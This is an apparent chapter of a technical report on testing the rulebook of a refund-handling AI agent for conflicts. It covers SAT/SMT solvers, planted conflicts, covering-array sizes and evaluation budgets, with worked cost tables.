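A solver can sometimes prove that an agent obeys a rule whatever its language model outputs. Shashank did this for the returns assistant by analysing the program that checks each tool call before it runs. The solver treated the model's proposed call as unknown. Of nine checkable rules, the program enforced eight for every possible proposal. It broke the ninth because that rule was part of the planted conflict. Without such a program, every rule depended on the model, and the solver's first counterexample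 was a $406 refund in the first turn.

The refund shop could enforce R2 and R3 this way, by having the payment software reject unapproved large refunds and all refunds to flagged accounts. R4 and R5 would still depend on what the language model writes, so the tester would need to check them by sampling its responses.

The checking program needs its own tests, especially if it relies on another language model. Im added model-based checks before database changes and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the summary given to the checker omitted facts such as the order's status, so the checker rejected valid requests.

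### Planting conflicts to measure what a method misses

Nobody has a complete list of the conflicts in a real rulebook, so a tester can't directly calculate what share of them a method finds. The tester can instead add some conflicts, run the method without revealing them, and count how many it finds.

Suppose a method finds nine of ten planted conflicts and 18 genuine ones. If genuine conflicts are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 18 / 0.9 = 20 of them, and the method has missed about two. But this estimate is rough because, with only ten planted conflicts, finding nine is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

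That estimate also fails if the planted conflicts are easier to find than genuine ones, which may be true of those in Shashank's code tasks. It helps to plant several kinds, such as conflicts that involve three rules, need four circumstances, or depend on the time between events, and to report the results for each kind separately. In *trajectory-judge*, an average would have hidden that the coded rules missed two types of fault entirely.

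One conflict can also hide another. Suppose the tester adds a sixth rule, that the assistant refunds every damaged item in the same conversation. This rule conflicts with R2 when a damaged item cost over $200 and approval can't be obtained. Only test 2 of the original six pairwise tests has all three circumstances. It also has a flagged account, and R3, R4 and R5 already conflict there under the original rules. A tester who stops at the first minimal conflicting set may miss the planted conflict, even though the table includes it.

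Testers can also plant faults to measure how well a set of tests detects a worse agent. Bhardwaj changes an agent's prompt, tools, model or context and calculates the share of changes that the tests detect. For the refund assistant, the tester could delete R2 from the prompt. If every test still passes, the tests may never have put the assistant in a situation where R2 applied, or the assistant may ask for approval without being told to. A test with a $350 refund and a manager on duty would distinguish these explanations.

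## How cost grows with the number of rules

The refund assistant's five rules form only 10 pairs and 10 triples, so a person could check them all in an afternoon. But as a rulebook gets longer, the number of pairs and triples grows much faster than the number of rules.

| Rules | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 230,300 |
| 405 | 81,810 | about 11 million | about 1.1 billion |

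The last row is OpenAI's Model Spec, as Xie and colleagues divided it. This growth matters to anyone who examines sets of rules one at a time, for example by asking a language model to write a scenario for each. At five seconds per request, covering every pair of 50 rules takes under two hours, and covering every set of four takes 13 days. Solvers and covering arrays avoid the problem because a single query or test can involve all the rules at once.

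A solver still needs a long time to list every conflict if there are many. Within one situation, a conflicting set of rules is minimal if removing any rule ends the conflict, so no minimal set can contain another. By Sperner's lemma, n rules can therefore have at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) minimal conflicting sets, which is 10 for five rules and about 126 trillion for 50.

A rulebook can reach that limit. Suppose each of 50 rules requires a different sentence in the assistant's reply, and the chat software cuts off every reply after 24 sentences. The assistant can follow any 24 of the rules together, so each of the 126 trillion possible sets of 25 rules is a separate conflict. Allowing longer replies would remove them all, so it makes more sense to find one conflict, repair it and search again than to list every conflict first.

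In program analysis, Chen, Sung and colleagues (2026) looked for a faster way to make such lists, in their case of minimal sets of software warnings that can't all be true. The tool in *Conflict Extraction in Probabilistic Datalog Analyses* separates unrelated warnings into groups and derives new conflicts from known ones without calling the solver. In two kinds of analysis, it found about six times as many conflicts in 30 minutes as MARCO, a general-purpose tool. Someone testing rules could use a similar shortcut. If R1 and R2 conflict over a $350 refund, a stricter R2 that requires approval above $100 must also conflict with R1 over that refund.

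### How many tests a covering array needs

The size of a covering array depends on the number of factors, and only indirectly on the number of rules. New rules usually add factors, but rules often share factors.

Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, explain a standard upper bound. Suppose a table has N rows and k factors with v values each, and a program fills it at random. A particular combination of t values has a 1/vᵗ chance of appearing in each row, so the whole table misses it with probability (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ. There are C(k, t) · vᵗ such combinations, so the average number missing is

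> C(k, t) · vᵗ · (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ.

If this average is below 1, at least one table must have no missing combinations, because a table can't miss a fraction of one. A covering array with N rows therefore exists whenever

> N > ln(C(k, t) · vᵗ) / ln(vᵗ / (vᵗ − 1)).

For 50 two-valued factors at strength 4, there are 230,300 sets of four factors with 16 combinations each, or 3,684,800 combinations in all. The formula gives 15.12 / 0.0645 = 234.3, so 235 tests are enough. The table compares the bound with the smallest test set sizes in the literature.

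| Two-valued factors | Strength 2: bound | Strength 2: smallest possible | Strength 4: bound | Strength 4: constructed table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 6 | 126 | 24 |
| 50 | 30 | 9 | 235 | 120 |
| 200 | 40 | 11 | 322 | 257 |

For ten factors at strength 4, the exact minimum is 24 tests. The figures of 120 and 257 come from *Roux-type Constructions for Covering Arrays of Strengths Three and Four*, by Colbourn, Martirosyan and colleagues. Smaller tables may exist, since the same paper lists 48 tests for 12 factors and Lawrence and colleagues later gave 24.

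The number of tests grows slowly with the number of factors because each test covers one combination of values for every set of four factors. With 50 factors, a single test covers 230,300 combinations. A random test covers on average a sixteenth of the combinations not yet covered, so a much larger number of combinations requires relatively few more tests. Going from 50 to 200 factors multiplies the number of combinations by about 280 but raises the bound on the number of tests only from 235 to 322.

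Raising the strength increases the number of tests much more. The denominator in the formula is close to 1/vᵗ, so the bound is roughly vᵗ times the logarithm of the number of combinations. For 50 two-valued factors, it rises from 235 tests at strength 4 to 1,317 at strength 6. Giving every factor a third value instead raises the bound at strength 4 to 1,348.

Doubling the length of a rulebook may require few extra tests if the new conflicts don't depend on more circumstances than the old ones. Adding exceptions to the existing rules can require more tests, because exceptions increase the number of circumstances that must be tested in combination.

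### Why a good table is usually enough

Lawrence and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that nobody had proved that finding the smallest covering array is NP-complete for the basic problem without constraints, although many papers state that it is. One of the cited proofs was about a more general problem, and another contained an error. However, *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) notes that choosing the single row that covers the most remaining combinations is NP-hard.

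A program can still guarantee a table no larger than the upper bound by using the *density algorithm*, which fills in each row one value at a time. It chooses the value that would leave the fewest combinations missing on average if the rest of the row were random, so each finished row covers at least as many missing combinations as a random row would on average. The main drawback is memory, because the program keeps track of every combination, and there are 18.8 billion of them for 54 three-valued factors at strength 6.

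Sarkar and Colbourn suggest filling most of the table at random and then adding a row for each combination still missing. In the same example, 12,402 random rows leave about 760 combinations uncovered, so the finished table has 13,162 rows, compared with 17,197 in the best table known at the time.

The last few combinations take a disproportionate share of the tests. A set of 72 random tests has a 99% chance of including any particular combination of four two-valued circumstances, however many other factors there are. The constructed table takes 120 tests to cover every such combination for 50 factors. *Partial Covering Arrays* (Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues, 2016) proves that tables allowed to miss a small share of combinations need significantly fewer rows. The saving is reasonable for a first search, but the missing 1% could include the combination of four circumstances that makes R1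 and R2 conflict.

Testers can also download a table from NIST's library. The statistician Ulrike Grömping counted 21,964 tables there in 2025, some of them substantially larger than the smallest known table for the same problem. If each row is run 29 times, ten unnecessary rows add 290 conversations with the agent.

### What makes a solver slow

The number of rules is a poor predictor of solver time. N-Check took only about five seconds longer on a rulebook of 39 rules than on one of 15, and Shashank's search was much faster for a returns assistant with 11 rules than for a checkout function with seven. These rulebooks are too small to show how long a search of several hundred rules would take.

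Solving time depends heavily on the kind of arithmetic in the rules. R2 only compares an amount with $200, which is easy for a solver, but multiplying two unknown quantities is harder. Shashank compared two translations of a pricing rule, one containing s · (100 − p) and the other (100 − p) · s. Solvers that treat numbers as strings of binary digits ran out of time. When Shashank wrote the same comparison in ordinary whole-number arithmetic, both expressions became the same polynomial, and the solver finished in under a second.

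Text can also make a formula very large. A rule about every character in a card number becomes up to 256 separate conditions, one for each possible position. The card-masking search was the slowest of Shashank's code tasks, although its witness is a single card number.

Each step in a history adds another copy of the variables and rules. The formula grows steadily, but the number of possible histories multiplies. In Shashank's proofs about finished programs, for example, proving the requirements for one version of the payment-retry program took one or two seconds. A version of the rate limiter, where each decision depends on earlier calls, took between 28 seconds and 12 minutes.

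Alternating between searching for situations and searching for answers can take more computation than either search alone. In counterexample-guided search, a new rule adds few rounds if each answer still works in many situations, but it can add thousands if each answer works for only one refund amount.

If the possible answers fit on a short list, each extra rule adds little computation. A new rule adds at most one condition per answer, so 50 rules and three answers give at most 150 conditions. The solver's worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of facts, but when the rules are simple, the solver rarely has to check every combination.

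Many quick queries can also take a long time in total. Shashank's study of four hardware designs ran about 39,700 proof tasks. One of the main kinds of task took a median of 0.82 seconds, and a full run took 6 to 26 minutes per design.

### Grouping rules

A tester can divide a large rulebook into groups and search each one separately. Fifty rules contain 1,225 pairs and 230,300 sets of four, while five separate groups of ten contain a total of 225 pairs and 1,050 sets of four. However, searching this way misses any conflict that involves rules from different groups.

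Grouping rules by the facts they depend on can put conflicting rules in different groups. R1 depends on membership and the delivery date, while R2 depends on the amount and the manager's approval. They share no facts, but they conflict because both govern the payment.

Grouping rules by action works for R1 and R2 but not for the flagged-account conflict. R1, R2 and R3 govern payments, while R4 and R5 govern what the assistant writes. The first group alone allows the assistant to refuse a flagged customer, and the second alone allows it to pay, so searching each group separately misses the conflict among R3, R4 and R5.

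To avoid this, the tester can link two rules if they govern the same action, or if one governs an action that triggers the other. For example, R3 forces a refusal, and a refusal triggers R4, so the two are linked. All rules connected through a chain of links go into one group. The refund assistant's five rules all end up in the same group, so grouping them saves no work, but a shop's rules about refunds and its rules about job applications would probably fall into separate groups.

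Rules that share a limit also need to be linked. For example, rules that each add sentences to the body of an email can conflict if the body must have fewer than seven sentences, as they do under one reading of Shashank's product-launch prompt.

### Checking only what changed

If a rule is added while the tools, the facts about the world and the existing rules stay the same, any new conflict must involve the new rule. Adding one rule to 50 creates 50 new pairs and 19,600 new sets of four, so the tester can skip the 230,300 sets of four that contain only old rules. A solver can likewise consider only situations in which the new rule applies.

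Deleting a rule normally can't create a conflict, because every answer that complied before still complies. But deleting an exception to a rule can create one, because it makes the rule stricter. The tester should treat any reworded rule as a deleted rule plus a new one.

The larger risk is a change outside the rulebook. For example, letting flagged customers keep their membership would make R1 and R3 conflict, and removing a tool for transferring customers to a colleague could also create a conflict. The tester therefore has to repeat the full search after any change to the tools or the world constraints.

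Checking only the changed rules saves solver time, but it may not reduce the number of conversations needed. A new rule changes the assistant's prompt, and Laddha and colleagues showed that the position of instructions affects which ones a model follows. The assistant might therefore start to break an old rule even if that rule is still compatible with all the others.

### Raising the strength only where it matters

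Many tests in a full table of strength 4 cover combinations that no rule mentions. Applying strength 4 only to the four factors in R1 and R2 reduced the refund assistant's table from 21 tests to 16.

Serra and colleagues prove that a table with an even number of tests includes every pair of values if each two-valued factor is "yes" in exactly half of the tests and no two columns are identical or exact opposites. The 16 combinations of four critical factors already meet these conditions, and the table can hold up to 6,435 factors in total. A tester with 50 factors and no world constraints therefore needs 16 tests instead of 120.

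World constraints can make this design impossible. If members and flagged accounts each appeared in half the table's tests and never overlapped, no test would have a customer who was neither. Choosing the wrong four factors as critical is still the more serious risk.

A solver can reduce the number of situations further. For the refund assistant, two witnesses represent all 18 conflicting situations. But a mistranslated rule can hide a conflict, and the assistant may also fail in situations where a compliant answer exists. Keeping a small pairwise table alongside the witnesses gives some protection against both problems.

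### A budget for the refund assistant

The full table at strength 4 has 21 tests. Suppose the shop wants a 95% chance of seeing any failure that occurs in 10% of runs, which requires 29 runs per test. A language model plays the customer, code checks the payments, and a judge model answers one question about R4 and another about R5. The times below are illustrative assumptions.

| Work | Amount | Time each | Total |
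|---|---|---|---|
| Solver queries | 30 | 1 second | 30 seconds |
| Conversations with the assistant | 21 × 29 = 609 | 1 minute | 10 hours 9 minutes |
| Questions for the judge model | 1,218 | 5 seconds | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| A person checks each situation | 21 | 5 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| A person reads a sample of conversations | 60 | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

The conversations take most of the computing time, and probably most of the money, because each involves several calls to a language model. A solver 100 times slower would still need only 50 minutes, compared with ten hours for the conversations. The shop can run 20 conversations at once, which reduces the ten hours to about half an hour. The longest step is then one person's review, which takes 4 hours and 45 minutes.

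The number of conversations is simply the number of tests times the number of runs. This makes it easy to compare plans:

| Plan | Tests | Runs each | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant, pairwise table plus a witness for R1 and R2 | 7 | 29 | 203 |
| Refund assistant, strength 4 | 21 | 29 | 609 |
| 50 factors, strength 4 | 120 | 29 | 3,480 |
| Refund assistant, strength 4, failures in 1% of runs | 21 | 299 | 6,279 |
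| 200 factors, strength 4 | 257 | 29 | 7,453 |

Looking for failures that occur in 1% of runs instead of 10% takes ten times as many runs, while going from 50 factors to 200 only about doubles the number. A shop with a limited budget should therefore decide which failures are serious enough to justify hundreds of runs, and test the rest less often. The early stopping that Bhardwaj tested avoided 78% of runs, and the same saving here would reduce 609 conversations to about 134.

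Finding rule conflicts takes far fewer conversations than measuring how reliably the assistant obeys the rules. A single compliant reply rules out a conflict, so the tester can start with one run of each test. In the 21-test table, eight situations have a flagged account and one makes R1 and R2 conflict, so the assistant must fail in nine. If the assistant complies half the time on tests without a conflict, five more runs of such a test have a 97% chance of producing at least one compliant reply. Rerunning the nine conflicting tests five times each brings the total to 21 + 9 × 5 = 66 conversations, plus a few for tests the assistant failed by mistake. A solver could check the failed tests for conflicts without any repeat runs.

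### The time people spend on questions and witnesses

Computers can run searches in parallel, but someone who knows what the shop intended has to decide what its rules should mean. In Shashank's studies, the checkout function required three decisions, and the hardware designs required 8 to 27 for each set of translated rules. The request for the gift-card program fits in a short message, but an automated review of the program approved seven requirements and produced 24 questions. At five minutes each, those questions would take two hours to answer.

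Extra computing can increase this work. Shashank's extra translations cost only about $25 and caught the misreading in the gift-card task, but they also held back 12 correct results, each of which then needed a person's attention. Accepting more results automatically would save time, but in the hardware study the looser acceptance rules also let through designs that violated their requirements.

Reviewers can spend more time on false alarms than on real conflicts. When Xie and colleagues' language model didn't have to write a concrete situation for each inconsistency, it reported 221, of which three were valid. At five minutes per report, a reviewer would need more than 18 hours to check them all. Under the stricter requirements, the model reported 13, of which five were valid, and checking them would take about an hour. Having the model write a concrete situation takes more computing per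 report, but the reviewer time it saves far outweighs that.

A tester can also reduce the work by showing the shop's owner only one example of each conflict. Shashank's questions are about the request rather than a particular program, so one answer applies to every program written for that request. Similarly, if the shop records its decision about R1 and R2, it can reuse that decision when it changes the assistant's model. It has to ask again only if the rules or the circumstances behind the decision change.
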